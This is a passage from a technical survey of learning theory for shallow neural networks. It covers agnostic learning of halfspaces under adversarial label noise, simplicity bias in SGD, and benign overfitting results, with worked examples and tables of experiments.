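When α is below 1, the loss is not convex in the weights, so training might not reach this minimum. But it does from at least one permitted starting point. Suppose the weights start at zero, half of the outer weights are positive, and gradient descent uses the exact average loss over the distribution. By the same symmetry, the second part of f stays at zero throughout training. The network then matches, at every step, logistic regression run with the learning rate multiplied by ((1 + α)/2)².

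This doesn't rule out a better network earlier in the run, and the 2021 theorem guarantees only that some step is good. On this distribution at OPT = 0.01, the average first step from zero weights points about 16 degrees away from the true direction, compared with 8 degrees at the minimum. A step in between could still be closer, and so could runs from other starting weights.

Ji and colleagues leave open whether a network of reasonable width can always reach O(OPT). The symmetry argument shows that the fully minimised network studied here does not always reach it. The argument does not apply if the hidden units have constant terms, because the part of the output that changes sign with x then need not be linear. An earlier theorem by Ziwei Ji and others shows that a wide ReLU network, stopped early, can match the best classifier of any kind, but the network may need to be exponentially wide.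 The question is open for Gaussian inputs even without constant terms, since logistic regression itself reaches Õ(OPT) there.

### Single neurons and multi-index models

Recent results on related models do not settle the question for networks trained by plain SGD. *Robustly Learning Monotone Single-Index Models* (Wang, Zarifis and colleagues, 2025) studies functions that depend on the input only through one weighted sum w·x and never decrease as that sum grows. These include halfspaces, even those with an off-centre boundary. For Gaussian inputs and adversarial label noise, the paper gives an efficient algorithm whose squared loss is within a constant factor of the best possible. Plain SGD follows the gradient of a loss, but this algorithm's updates use a direction that the researchers construct from the properties of Gaussian inputs and monotone functions.

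*Agnostic Learning of Arbitrary ReLU Activation under Gaussian Marginals* (Guo and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives evidence that ordinary gradient methods can limit the achievable error. Its algorithm fits a single ReLU neuron max(0, w·x + b) to real-valued labels and achieves a squared loss within a constant multiple of the best, for any constant term b. The paper also proves that no efficient method can do this if it uses the labels y only through averages of y times a function of x, as many forms of gradient descent on the squared loss do.

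The difficulty arises when b is very negative, so that the neuron is active on only a tiny share of the inputs. An adversary can then give small positive labels to inputs on the opposite side. These labels add little to the squared loss, which grows with the square of their size, but their effect on the weights is proportional to their size and can outweigh that of the neuron. A halfspace through the centre of Gaussian data has no such rare region, so the lower bound does not apply to the setting of Frei and colleagues. For a ReLU neuron with b = 0, minimising a convex loss reaches a constant multiple of the best loss. Diakonikolas and colleagues contrast this with their negative result for halfspaces.

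Work on networks themselves has mostly concerned richer targets. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) shows that a two-layer network trained one layer at a time learns many functions of a few hidden directions in the input, from a number of examples proportional to the dimension. The theorem uses the word "agnostically" for this learning, but it guarantees a test error that vanishes as the dimension grows, which is impossible if an adversary corrupts a fixed share of the labels.

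## Does the trained network do better than a linear classifier?

The 2021 theorem compares the leaky ReLU network only with the best halfspace, even though the network can learn far more complicated boundaries than a straight line. The theorem doesn't rule out the network doing much better. Frei and colleagues tested whether it does on synthetic data in the plane, where they could calculate the best accuracy any classifier can reach. On their main task, the network learned an almost straight boundary, although a more flexible rule would have been far more accurate. On another task, it clearly beat every halfspace.

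### Two clusters and a flipped strip

The inputs for the main task come from two round Gaussian clusters with unit variance, centred at (−3, 0) and (3, 0). Frei and colleagues removed all points within 0.5 of the vertical axis and labelled the rest −1 on the left and +1 on the right. They then flipped the label of every point within distance b of the axis, and flipped each remaining label with probability 10%.

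The vertical axis gets the whole flipped strip wrong. A rule that predicts the flipped label inside the strip and the original label outside it errs only on the random flips. Widening the strip makes the vertical axis worse, but it makes the strip rule slightly better because fewer points are exposed to random flips:

| OPT | Outer edge b of the strip | Share of the data in the strip | Accuracy of the vertical axis | Best possible accuracy |
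|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | no strip | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.15 | 1.46 | 6% | 85% | 91% |
| 0.25 | 2.05 | 17% | 75% | 92% |
| 0.30 | 2.25 | 22% | 70% | 92% |
| 0.40 | 2.58 | 33% | 60% | 93% |

The network had 1,000 hidden units, a leak of 0.1 and random starting weights with variance 1/1,000. It trained on 20,000 examples, using each once, with a learning rate of 0.01. Frei and colleagues kept the version that did best on the held-out examples and measured its accuracy on 100,000 new ones. They repeated this with ten random seeds at each noise level.

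The average accuracy was almost exactly 1 − OPT up to OPT = 0.30, and slightly higher beyond that. This is much better than the theorem guarantees, since its bound is uninformative at all of these noise levels, but it is far below the best possible accuracy. At OPT = 0.25, the network got about 75% of the labels right, and its boundary was nearly the vertical axis.

The slight excess above OPT = 0.30 may come from the choice of halfspace used for comparison. A tilted line does a little better than the vertical axis whenever there is a strip, although Frei and colleagues argue from symmetry that the vertical axis is the best halfspace. A small tilt changes the prediction only for points close to the axis and far above or below the centre. Those points lie in the strip, so the tilted line matches their flipped labels. At a nominal OPT of 0.40, a line tilted by about 63 degrees gets about 63%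 of the labels right instead of 60%. At 0.25, the best tilt gains only about one percentage point. Picking the best of 200 checkpoints would also favour checkpoints where the boundary happened to tilt usefully.

Whether the straight boundary is a failure depends on which labels are used to score it. On the clean labels, the vertical axis makes no mistakes, while the strip rule misclassifies the entire strip, which is 17% of the data at OPT = 0.25. So a network can beat the best halfspace on this task only by learning the adversary's labels. The straight boundary is better for a user who wants the original rule.

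### Changing the network and the training

Frei and colleagues varied the set-up to see whether the straight boundary was an accident of their settings:

| Change | Result on the strip task |
|---|---|
| tanh units instead of leaky ReLU | same accuracy, nearly straight boundary |
| Learning rate 0.001 | almost perfectly straight, even at OPT = 0.40 |
| Learning rate 0.1 | similar accuracy, but a rougher boundary that depends on the starting weights |
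| Starting variance 1/m² | similar accuracy, straighter boundary |
| Starting variance 1 | similar accuracy, jagged boundary that still roughly follows the line |
| 100 passes through the data in batches of 32 | same accuracy, less variation between seeds |
| 100,000 hidden units | no visible difference |
| Trainable constant terms and outer weights, starting variance 1/m | close to the best possible accuracy |
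| The same, starting variance 1/m⁴ | almost exactly straight |

Training on 100,000 examples instead of 20,000 made no discernible difference either.

A random part of the network's initial output can explain the jagged boundaries at a starting variance of 1. This part is the same at x and −x, and its typical size is about 0.27 times the length of x when the variance is 1 and about 0.009 times when it is 1/1,000. The linear rule with the lowest logistic loss at OPT = 0.25 outputs about 0.5 · x₁. Unless training removes the random part, it is more than half as large as the learned part when the variance is 1 and about one-fiftieth as large when it is 1/1,000.

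These runs provide little evidence about memorisation, because none of them made repeated passes with a network wide enough to memorise the data. A network with 1,000 units is too small to fit arbitrary labels on 20,000 points, however many passes it is trained for. The width theorem of Brutzkus and colleagues implies that 40,000 units would be enough, so the network with 100,000 units had the capacity, but it saw each example only once.

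### Why the network cannot follow the strip

Without constant terms, the network gives the same label to every point on a ray from the origin. Along the horizontal axis to the right, the labels are all −1 up to b, the edge of the strip, and mostly +1 after that. The network must therefore get one of these two stretches wrong. Most of the points lie beyond the strip, so it makes the fewest errors by predicting +1 for the whole ray and misclassifying the points in the strip.

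Rays close to the vertical are an exception, because they leave the strip only far from the centre, where there are hardly any points. A classifier that gave those rays the flipped label would be more accurate than the vertical axis. But the best classifier that is constant along rays reaches only about 67% accuracy at OPT = 0.40, compared with 93% for the strip rule.

Adding layers does not remove this limit. If a leaky ReLU layer has no constant terms, multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, and so the same holds for a network of any number of such layers. *Lottery Tickets with Nonzero Biases* (2021) proves the corresponding fact for plain ReLU networks. On one-dimensional inputs, the graph of such a network without constant terms is a straight line on each side of zero, whatever its depth.

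With a single hidden layer, the restriction is tighter. The output splits, as in the previous section, into a linear function h(x) and a part that is the same at x and −x, so

h(x) = (f(x) − f(−x))/2.

If the network labels x as +1 and −x as −1, then f(x) is positive and f(−x) is negative, so h(x) is positive. The network therefore agrees with the halfspace defined by h wherever it gives opposite points opposite labels.

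Apart from the random flips, opposite points in the strip task always have opposite labels. At any such pair, the network can either agree with a halfspace or give both points the same label and get one of them wrong. Giving both the same label is no better than guessing at random, so it helps only on the near-vertical rays where the halfspace is wrong more than half the time.

This argument also applies to some smooth units, because it does not need the scaling property. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) lists activation functions that are the sum of a linear function and an even one, including the leaky ReLU and GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU. A network with one hidden layer of GELU units and no constant terms could not represent the strip rule either.

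The previous section showed that fully minimising the logistic loss gives a linear function when x with label y is as common as −x with label −y. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2024), in *When Are Bias-Free ReLU Networks Effectively Linear Networks?*, prove a stronger result for networks that start from small weights and train both layers with very small steps. If the inputs are symmetric about the origin and the target changes sign with x, the network learns in the same way as a linear network throughout training, although a plain ReLU network takes exactly twice as long as the linear one. The strip task has this symmetry on average, but a finite sample has it only approximately.

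Imposing the symmetry on the data can do harm. An earlier analysis by Kaifeng Lyu and others used data augmentation that adds (−x, −y) for every example (x, y). Zhang, Saxe and Latham point out that when no line can separate the data, the added examples may prevent a network from learning a task it could otherwise have learned.

### Why tanh needs a different explanation

A tanh network without constant terms can represent the strip rule. For example,

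f(x) = 2 tanh(x₁/3.7) − tanh(2x₁)

is negative for x₁ between 0 and about 2.03 and positive beyond that, with the signs reversed on the left. This is almost exactly the best rule at OPT = 0.25. It works because tanh levels off. The second term dominates near the axis but soon stops growing, and the first overtakes it farther out. The output can therefore change sign along a ray, which is impossible with leaky ReLU units.

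The network could express the rule but did not learn it, so the explanation must lie in the training, and probably in the size of the weights. With a starting variance of 1/1,000, the input to a hidden unit is typically about 0.1 for a point at the centre of a cluster. Since tanh(0.1) is 0.0997, every unit is almost linear at the start. Learning the best linear rule at OPT = 0.25 moves each unit's weights by only about 0.015, because the change is spread over a thousand units, so the units stay in their linear range. Some of them would need weights many times larger to represent the strip. Nobody has proved that SGD cannot find such weights, and a run with much larger starting weights might end differently.

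### Constant terms and more layers

A constant term lets a unit change slope away from the origin, and two such changes are enough for the strip. For example, the output can fall as x₁ goes from −1.02 to 1.02 and rise at the same rate on either side. If it is zero at x₁ = 0, it is also zero at about ±2.04, the edges of the strip when OPT = 0.25.

SGD does not always make use of a network's constant terms. With 1,000 units and a variance of 1/m⁴, the starting weights were about one millionth, and the network learned a straight line. With starting weights of about 0.03, it learned the strip. Zhang, Saxe and Latham cite a possible cause that Holzmüller and Steinwart found in leaky ReLU networks with constant terms and one-dimensional inputs. On certain data, the constants stay close to their starting value of zero, and the network performs linear regression.

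Frei and colleagues also report near-optimal results for a network with three hidden layers. Its accuracy was higher at OPT = 0.40 than at OPT = 0.15, and so is the best possible rule's accuracy. In their preprint, they define this network once as an ordinary network without constant terms and once as a residual network with them. In a residual network, each layer adds its output to its input.

The reported accuracy is possible only if the network has constant terms. Without them, a network of any depth can reach at most about 86% accuracy at OPT = 0.15 and 67% at OPT = 0.40, so accuracy would have to fall as the strip widened. Residual connections alone would not raise this limit, because adding a layer's input to its output preserves the scaling property. The experiment is therefore evidence that a deeper network with constant terms can learn the strip, but it does not show that depth is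 the reason.

### A rule that suits the network

Frei and colleagues also built a task whose labels are constant along rays. The inputs follow a standard Gaussian in the plane, and the label is −1 inside a wedge around the upward vertical axis, where x₂ ≥ c|x₁|, and +1 everywhere else. There is no random noise, so a perfect classifier exists. If the wedge's opening angle is 2θ radians, the best halfspace has error 1/2 − θ/π, which is 40% for a 36-degree wedge.

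The function c|x₁| − x₂ gives the right label everywhere. It is the sum of an even function and a linear one, which is the form that one hidden layer allows. A few leaky ReLU units can produce it, because σ(z) + σ(−z) = (1 − α)|z| and σ(z) − σ(−z) = (1 + α)z.

With the same settings as before, SGD found a boundary that bent to follow the wedge, and the network did clearly better than the best halfspace. The results hardly varied between the ten starting points. So plain SGD does not always produce a straight boundary. Bending the boundary could help the leaky ReLU network much more here than on the strip task, where it could help only a little.

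The wedge task can be seen as a half-plane task with some labels flipped by an adversary. The clean rule is +1 below the horizontal axis and −1 above it, and the adversary has flipped the labels above the axis but outside the wedge. As the network's error on the corrupted labels approaches zero, its error on the clean labels approaches OPT. The theorem bounds only the error on corrupted labels, so this doesn't contradict it.

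### Does training begin with a linear rule?

In 2019 Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues proposed, with supporting experiments, that a linear classifier can explain much of a network's performance early in training. In 2020 Wei Hu, Lechao Xiao and others proved a version of this for very wide networks trained with the squared loss on inputs with independent coordinates. Also in 2020, Harshay Shah and colleagues reported a broader *simplicity bias*, in which networks tend to learn simple classifiers even when more complex ones would do better on new data. The network with constant terms and tiny starting weights behaved this way on the strip task.

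Frei and colleagues present their theorem as support for Nakkiran's hypothesis, but the support is limited because the theorem bounds the network's error without describing its decision boundary. The theorem also covers the wedge task, where the boundary is plainly not a line. It does not establish that a linear phase comes before a more complex one.

Later work describes the learned function more directly. *Towards Understanding Learning in Neural Networks with Linear Teachers* (2021) finds in experiments that leaky ReLU networks trained by SGD on linearly separable data often become approximately linear. It proves that this must happen if the units' weights converge to two clusters, and gives a condition under which they do. *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data* (2022) proves that if the training inputs are nearly orthogonal, training with very small steps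 eventually produces a linear boundary.

Both results concern where training ends, so they do not test the claim about its early stages. The equivalence of Zhang, Saxe and Latham covers the whole of training, but it depends on symmetric data and on leaving out constant terms. Experiments in *Bias-driven Alignment of Linear and ReLU Networks* suggest that linear learning is not caused by leaving out the constants. ReLU networks with constant terms closely tracked linear models during training, and including the constants made the course of training simpler.

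### Clusters that no halfspace can separate

At the end of their paper, Frei and colleagues asked whether overparameterised networks can learn rules richer than halfspaces from noisy data. *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which they can. The data form four Gaussian clusters. Those centred at μ₁ and −μ₁ are labelled +1, and those centred at μ₂ and −μ₂, in a perpendicular direction, are labelled −1. Random noise then flips each label with a small probability ν.

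Each class is symmetric about the origin, so every halfspace through the origin gets exactly half of the clean labels right, and a guarantee relative to the best halfspace is useless here. But a network with one hidden layer and no bias terms can represent the function |μ₁·x| − |μ₂·x|, which classifies the clusters almost perfectly.

Xu and colleagues train a plain ReLU network with fixed outer weights by full-batch gradient descent on the logistic loss. They prove that, with high probability, the training goes through two stages:

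1. After a single step, the network fits every training label, including the flipped ones. Its error on new clean examples is close to 50%.
2. From about n^0.01 steps, up to a constant factor, until √n steps, it still fits every training label. Its error on new clean examples is now close to zero.

This delayed jump from chance to good performance is called *grokking*. It happens here because the network is approximately linear after the first step. The training inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another, so a linear rule can fit any labels on them, but no linear rule can predict the labels of new inputs. In later steps, the hidden units turn towards the four cluster centres. The example fits the idea that networks learn a linear rule first, but here that rule fits only the training set, so stopping after one step would leave the network at chance on new inputs.

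The proof covers at most √n steps because it requires the factor g, which scales each example's update, to be nearly equal across the training set. Otherwise, the flipped labels could have too much influence on what the hidden units learn. The theorem's assumptions also imply that the number of dimensions d is at least n^5.02, ignoring constants, which is about ten billion for 100 training examples.

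Xu and colleagues describe a 2022 result by Frei and others in which a network learns the clusters without memorising the flipped labels, though the cluster centres lie farther from the origin. If training stops early, the network classifies new clean examples perfectly while its training error stays close to the noise rate. In both results, the flips are random, which leaves a large majority of correct labels in every cluster. Neither result covers an adversary who concentrates the flips in one part of a cluster.

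## What happens if training goes on until every flipped label is fitted?

The 2021 proof does not cover training that continues until a network fits the flipped labels, because it requires a new example at every step. Frei and colleagues proved in *Benign Overfitting without Linearity*, presented at the Conference on Learning Theory in 2022, that a network can match every flipped label and still classify new points almost perfectly. Their result requires data with far more dimensions than examples. Niladri Chatterji and Philip Long had proved the same for linear classifiers in 2021, on nearly the same kind of data.

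### Two clusters in many dimensions

In the 2022 setting, the clean label ỹ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is

x = ỹμ + z,

where μ is a fixed vector and z is random with mean zero. The coordinates of z are independent and have light tails, as in a standard Gaussian. The inputs therefore form two clusters centred at μ and −μ. As in the 2021 theorem, an adversary flips labels at an average rate of at most ν.

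The network has one hidden layer of any width, with outer weights fixed at ±1/√m as before. Its units use a leaky ReLU with the corner at zero rounded off. Training is full-batch gradient descent on the logistic loss, on a fixed sample of n examples. For a permitted failure probability δ and a large constant C, which the theorem leaves unspecified, the main conditions are:

1. The dimension d is at least C times the larger of n‖μ‖² and n² log(n/δ).
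2. ‖μ‖² is at least C log(n/δ), and n is at least C log(1/δ).
3. The flip rate ν is at most 1/C.
4. The learning rate η is at most about 1/(Cd²), and the starting weights, taken as one long vector, have a typical length of at most η.

Then with probability at least 1 − 2δ, gradient descent brings the training loss below any chosen level and matches every training label, while the error on corrupted test labels is at most

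ν + 2exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(Cd)).

The second term bounds the error on clean labels. It approaches zero as n‖μ‖⁴ becomes much larger than d, whereas the 2021 bound is always a multiple of OPT. For Gaussian clusters with random flips, a lower bound by Christophe Giraud and Nicolas Verzelen shows that no method can improve on this bound except in its constants, including the one in the exponent.

### An average that memorises

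A plain average can already fit flipped labels without harm. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks from KKT Conditions*, use it to explain their own results. Multiply each training input by its label, add them all up, and classify a point x by the sign of w·x, where

w = Σ y_i x_i.

If n = 100, ν = 0.1, ‖μ‖² = 1,000, d = 1,000,000 and z is standard Gaussian, the 90 correctly labelled examples each contribute μ plus a random vector to w, and the ten flipped ones each contribute −μ plus a random vector. So w is 80μ plus the sum of 100 random vectors. Each random vector has length about 1,000, and they are nearly perpendicular to one another, so their sum has length about 10,000.

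The vector w matches a point's label when the product of that label and w·x is positive. For a new point, we use the clean label.

| Point | From the point itself | From the cluster centres | Typical noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| New point | none | +80,000 | 10,000 |
| Training point, correct label | +1,001,000 | +79,000 | 10,000 |
| Training point, flipped label | +1,001,000 | −81,000 | 10,000 |

Each training point is one of the terms in w, so its squared length contributes to w's output for that point. For a flipped point, this term is twelve times the 81,000 opposing it, so w matches the flipped label. A new point has no such term. The cluster centres contribute 80,000 to its output, which is nearly eight standard deviations above zero, so w practically never misclassifies it.

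The angle between w and μ is about 76 degrees. This tilt does little harm here because the cluster centres are about 32 units from the origin and the points vary by only about one unit in any fixed direction. The same tilt would ruin a classifier on data spread evenly in the plane.

This works only if the signal ‖μ‖² is neither too weak nor too strong. Its contribution to a new point, of order n‖μ‖², must exceed the noise, of order √(nd), but stay below d, the amount a flipped point contributes to its own classification. With n = 100 and d = 1,000,000, ‖μ‖² must be roughly between 100 and 10,000. At ‖μ‖² = 100, the average misclassifies about 21% of new points. At 20,000, it classifies new points perfectly but no longer matches the flipped labels. *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification* (2025) notes that benign overfitting is least well understood when the signal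 is strong, although one would expect a strong signal to help. It adds that even for linear classifiers, researchers have studied noisy labels much less than clean ones.

The adversary's choice of which ten labels to flip hardly matters. *Benign overfitting of non-smooth neural networks beyond lazy training* (Xu and Gu, 2023) uses a bound on sums of nearly perpendicular random vectors that holds for all choices of signs at once. In the example, this bound limits the random part of w to a length of about 11,200, even if the adversary sees the whole training set before choosing. The adversary can also lower the 80,000 by about 1,000 by flipping the points farthest along μ. Even then, a new point would be about seven standard deviations from being misclassified.

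### Why the flipped examples do not take over

The first step of gradient descent produces something close to this average. The starting weights are so small that the network's outputs are almost zero, so the factor g that scales each example's update is close to 1/2. The step therefore adds to each hidden unit's weights a multiple of Σ σ′(w_j·x_i) y_i x_i, which is an average with weights between α and 1. Frei and colleagues prove that the network matches every training label after this one step.

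When the network first fits all the labels, including the flipped ones, it has almost no confidence in them. With d = 1,000,000, the learning rate is at most 10⁻¹², and the outputs on the training points are still below 10⁻⁸. The remaining steps increase the network's confidence, but the flipped examples could come to dominate those steps. In the 2021 analysis, g shrinks on correctly labelled examples and approaches 1 on flipped ones, because the network contradicts the flipped labels. Here the network has fitted the flipped labels, so g shrinks on those examples too, and the proof must show that it shrinks about as fast as on the correctly labelled ones.

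This is the *loss-ratio bound*. For any two training examples and at every step, the ratio of their factors satisfies

g_i/g_j ≤ 16C₁²/α²,

where C₁ is a constant that limits, among other things, how far the squared lengths of the inputs can be from d. Chatterji and Long had proved a bound of this kind for logistic regression.

The bound holds because the training inputs are nearly perpendicular. An update on one example then barely changes the network's output on the others, and one step raises y_i f(x_i) by roughly

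(η/n) · g_i · ‖∇f(x_i)‖².

An example with a larger g gains confidence faster, which lowers its g. The squared gradient lies between α²‖x_i‖² and ‖x_i‖², so for inputs of equal length it differs between examples by a factor of at most 1/α². If α = 0.5, that factor is 4, so an example with g = 0.4 gains confidence at least ten times as fast as one with g = 0.01, and the gap between them closes. The constants 16 and C₁² allow for inputs of unequal length and for the small effects that examples have on one another.

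The rest of the proof follows from this bound. Let Ĝ be the average of g over the training set.

1. On a new clean point, each correctly labelled example raises ỹf(x) on average by at least g · α²‖μ‖²/2, up to the common factor η/n. A flipped example lowers it by at most g · 3‖μ‖²/2. If ν is small enough, the loss-ratio bound keeps the flipped examples' share of the total g small, and ỹf(x) rises by at least a constant times η‖μ‖²Ĝ per step.
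2. The length of the weights grows more slowly than one might expect. The gradients of the n examples are each about √d long and nearly perpendicular, so their average is only about √(d/n) long. The weights lengthen by at most a constant times η√(d/n)Ĝ per step.
3. Dividing the first rate by the second shows that the average of ỹf(x), relative to the length of the weights, is at least of order ‖μ‖²√(n/d). In the example this is 10, before constants.
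4. Moving an input by some distance changes the output by at most that distance times the length of the weights. With the light tails of z, the probability that ỹf(x) is negative is then exponentially small in the square of this ratio, which is n‖μ‖⁴/d.

The training loss goes to zero by the argument that Frei and Gu used for smooth activations. The gradient's component along the true direction is at least α‖μ‖Ĝ/4, so Ĝ must shrink as the gradient shrinks. Each misclassified training example contributes at least 1/(2n) to Ĝ, so the network makes no training errors once Ĝ is below 1/(2n).

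The bound on new points applies from the first step onwards, however long training continues. The neural tangent kernel does not describe the networks the bound covers, because even the first step moves their weights by a multiple of their starting length, and the weights grow without limit as the loss goes to zero.

### How many flips the proof allows

The theorem allows a constant share of flipped labels, but the proof makes that constant tiny. It needs

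ν ≤ 1/(8 · C_r · (1 + 3/α²)), with C_r = 16C₁²/α²,

and it takes C₁ to be at least 4. For α = 1, where the unit is linear, this permits at most one flipped label in about 8,000. For α = 0.1, it permits one in about 60 million. A training set would then need tens of millions of examples to contain even one flipped label on average, and more than 10¹⁵ dimensions to satisfy the first condition.

The proof also has two steps that are not rigorous, as Wang, Zhang and Arora (2024) point out in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*. The first applies a probability bound to both clusters together, and treating each cluster separately repairs it. The second averages over new points as if the slopes of the hidden units did not depend on the point. To repair it, Wang and colleagues add the condition that d is at most ‖μ‖⁴/C.

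The extra condition makes ‖μ‖² much larger than √d. A single correctly labelled training example x₁ is then enough to classify most new points, since y₁x₁·x has a signal of ‖μ‖² and noise of about √d. The repaired theorem therefore does not cover data on which a network has to combine many examples to predict well. The worked example is one such case. There ‖μ‖² and √d both equal 1,000, so one training example would classify only about 84% of new points correctly, while the average of a hundred would classify practically all of them correctly.

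Experiments suggest that the effect holds under much weaker conditions than the proofs require. Wang and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,000 hidden units on 100 examples from two Gaussian clusters in 1,000 dimensions, with 10% of the labels flipped at random. They used *adversarial training*, which replaces each training input at every step with the nearby input that the network classifies worst. The training loss went to zero, and the error on similarly altered test inputs approached the 10% flip rate, though it was higher when the clusters were closer together. The dimension was far below n² = 10,000, so these runs violated the theorem's first condition even with C = 1.

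### Where training ends up

The 2023 paper describes the network that training approaches in the end, rather than following the training step by step. It studies *gradient flow*, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small, and uses the ordinary leaky ReLU because the argument requires exact homogeneity.

The logistic loss never reaches zero, so once a network fits all its training labels, its weights keep growing. Their direction can still settle down. Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li, and independently Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky, proved in 2020 that for homogeneous networks it does, provided the training loss becomes small enough. The limit is linked to *margin maximisation*, the problem of finding the shortest weights W for which y_i f(x_i) is at least 1 on every training example. The limiting direction satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for this problem,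 which any optimal solution must meet. They require that

W = Σ λ_i y_i ∇f(x_i), with every λ_i ≥ 0,

and that λ_i is zero unless y_i f(x_i) is exactly 1. For a linear classifier, the KKT conditions guarantee the largest possible margin. For a network they do not, because a solution can satisfy them without being optimal.

On nearly perpendicular inputs, these conditions almost determine the weights λ_i. The other examples contribute very little to the output on x_i, so the example's own term must bring it up to 1:

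λ_i · ‖∇f(x_i)‖² ≈ 1.

Every λ_i is therefore positive. If the inputs have equal lengths, the largest λ_i exceeds the smallest by a factor of at most about 1/α². An earlier result by Frei and others, on leaky ReLU networks with high-dimensional data, shows that such a network has a linear decision boundary. Combining the two, Frei and colleagues prove that the limiting network classifies every point by the sign of w·x, with

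w = Σ s_i y_i x_i,

where the s_i are proportional to the λ_i. This is the average from the worked example, except that some examples may count up to about 1/α² times as much as others. The result holds at any width and from any starting weights.

The range of the s_i determines how many flips the network can withstand. In the worst case, every flipped example counts 1/α² times as much as every correct one, and the correct labels still outweigh the flipped ones if ν/α² is below 1 − ν. That allows flip rates up to 20% at α = 0.5 and about 1% at α = 0.1. The paper's stated limit is stricter, at 0.49α², or about 12% and 0.5%. For the maximum-margin linear classifier, the limit is 49%. These figures are far better than those from the 2022 proof, but they apply only to random flips.

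The inputs must be very close to perpendicular. For inputs of equal length, define p as their squared length divided by the product of n and the largest inner product between two of them. The theorem requires p ≥ 3 for a linear classifier and p ≥ 3/α³ for a network. The worked example illustrates the averaging, but the theorem doesn't cover it because its p is only about 2. Raising d to ten million gives p ≈ 8, so the linear theorem applies and no example counts more than about 1.4 times as much as another. However, this also raises the noise to about 32,000, and the plain average would misclassify about 0.6% of new points. A network with α = 0.1 needs p ≥ 3,000, which for 100 examples takes over a trillion dimensions, and the clusters would have to be much farther apart for the signal to stand out from the noise.

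This approach also covers new kinds of data. One has k clusters, each with its own label, whose centres are nearly perpendicular. Another has no clusters, and the clean label is the sign of the first coordinate of a Gaussian input. That coordinate has variance d^ρ, with ρ between 1/2 and 1, and the others have variance 1. Some points lie arbitrarily close to the boundary, as in the Gaussian case of the 2021 theorem, but the error above ν still shrinks like d^(1/2−ρ), up to logarithmic factors. For ρ = 3/4, d has to grow at least as fast as n⁴, and the error above ν in a million dimensions is about 3%, ignoring constants.

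### Plain ReLU and convolutional networks

Both approaches so far assume that the activation has a slope of at least α everywhere, which a plain ReLU does not. Xu and Gu do without this assumption for the two-cluster data. They show that each training example initially activates a fixed share of the hidden units whose outer weight has the same sign as its label, and that enough units stay active throughout training. Their proof requires a width of at least order log n, which is still modest, and a signal ‖μ‖² of at least order √(d/n), up to logarithms.

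Xu and Gu's theorem covers both the ordinary leaky ReLU and the plain ReLU, and it does not need the extra condition that repairs the 2022 proof. The adversary may flip any share of the training labels up to a small constant. That limit is again unspecified, but Xu and Gu suggest a value on the order of one in a thousand. The clean error is at most exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(Cd)). The theorem also guarantees a training loss of ε in roughly 1/ε steps instead of 1/ε². With 100 examples, ε has to be below 0.005 to guarantee that the network fits every label, so the bound on the number of steps is about 200 times smaller.

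*Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies a simple model of images. Each input has two patches, one containing ỹμ, which determines the true label, and the other containing only Gaussian noise. The network applies the same filters to both patches, so it has to learn to recognize the relevant pattern in either one. Each label flips at random with a small probability ν.

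The proof splits each filter into its starting value, a multiple of μ, and a multiple of each training example's noise patch. The multiple of μ measures how well the filter has learned the rule, and the multiples of the noise patches measure how much it has memorised. A new image's noise patch is nearly perpendicular to the training patches, so what the filter has memorised barely affects its output on that image. As in the 2022 proof, the losses of all examples fall at about the same rate, which keeps the flipped labels from reversing the multiple of μ. The error on corrupted labels is at most ν + exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(Cs⁴d)), where s is the standard deviation of the noise. If n‖μ‖⁴ is too small compared with s⁴d, fitting the flipped labels harms classification of new images.

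*Benign Overfitting in Deep Neural Networks under Lazy Training* (2023) proves that a deep ReLU network can reach both zero training error and the best possible test error. The result covers only *lazy training*, in which the weights stay close to their starting values, as in neural tangent kernel theory.

### How much freedom the adversary has

The results for networks with one hidden layer and for linear classifiers differ in who chooses the flips:

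| Result | Classifier | Flips | Largest flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and Long | maximum-margin linear | adversarial | small constant |
| Frei and colleagues, 2022 | smoothed leaky ReLU, any width | adversarial | small constant |
| Xu and Gu | ReLU and leaky ReLU | adversarial | small constant |
| Kou and colleagues | convolutional ReLU | random | small constant |
| Frei and colleagues, 2023 | maximum-margin linear | random | 49% |
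| Frei and colleagues, 2023 | leaky ReLU, any width | random | 0.49α² |

The 2023 paper uses the randomness of the flips only to show that the average classifies new points correctly. The average is nearly uniform for any labelling, because that depends only on the inputs being nearly perpendicular. For two opposite clusters, the bound on sums of random vectors suggests that an adversary could do little more damage than random flips, though the paper does not prove this. With k clusters, however, an adversary who can flip a fraction 1/k of the labels can flip every label in one cluster, and the average then gives that whole cluster the wrong label.

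The three adversarial results avoid this problem. Each of their two clusters holds half the data, and the adversary can flip only a small share of the labels, so correct labels always form a large majority in both. Nearly all the points are also about equally far from the true boundary, so the adversary cannot do extra damage by flipping distant ones. The adversary in the 2021 theorem can outnumber the correct labels in part of the data and can also flip distant points, which is one reason that theorem guarantees so much less accuracy.

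All the results that go beyond lazy training also need many more dimensions than examples. In 2022 Frei and colleagues left open whether a network can fit flipped labels harmlessly when there are more examples than dimensions. Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2025), in *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization*, show that it can if the starting weights are specially chosen. Their inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of fixed dimension. Some hidden units start out active only on small caps of the sphere, and the caps shrink as the sample grows. Gradient flow then learns a smooth function plus a narrow spike at each training point that corrects the smooth function's error there.

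As the sample grows, the network comes to predict labels like its training labels, flips included, as well as any classifier could, whatever fixed rule relates those labels to the inputs. If the flips are random and their rate is below one half, the network therefore recovers the true rule. But if an adversary has flipped most of the labels in some region, the best prediction there is the flipped label, and the network learns it.

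## When does fitting the flipped labels spoil the classifier?

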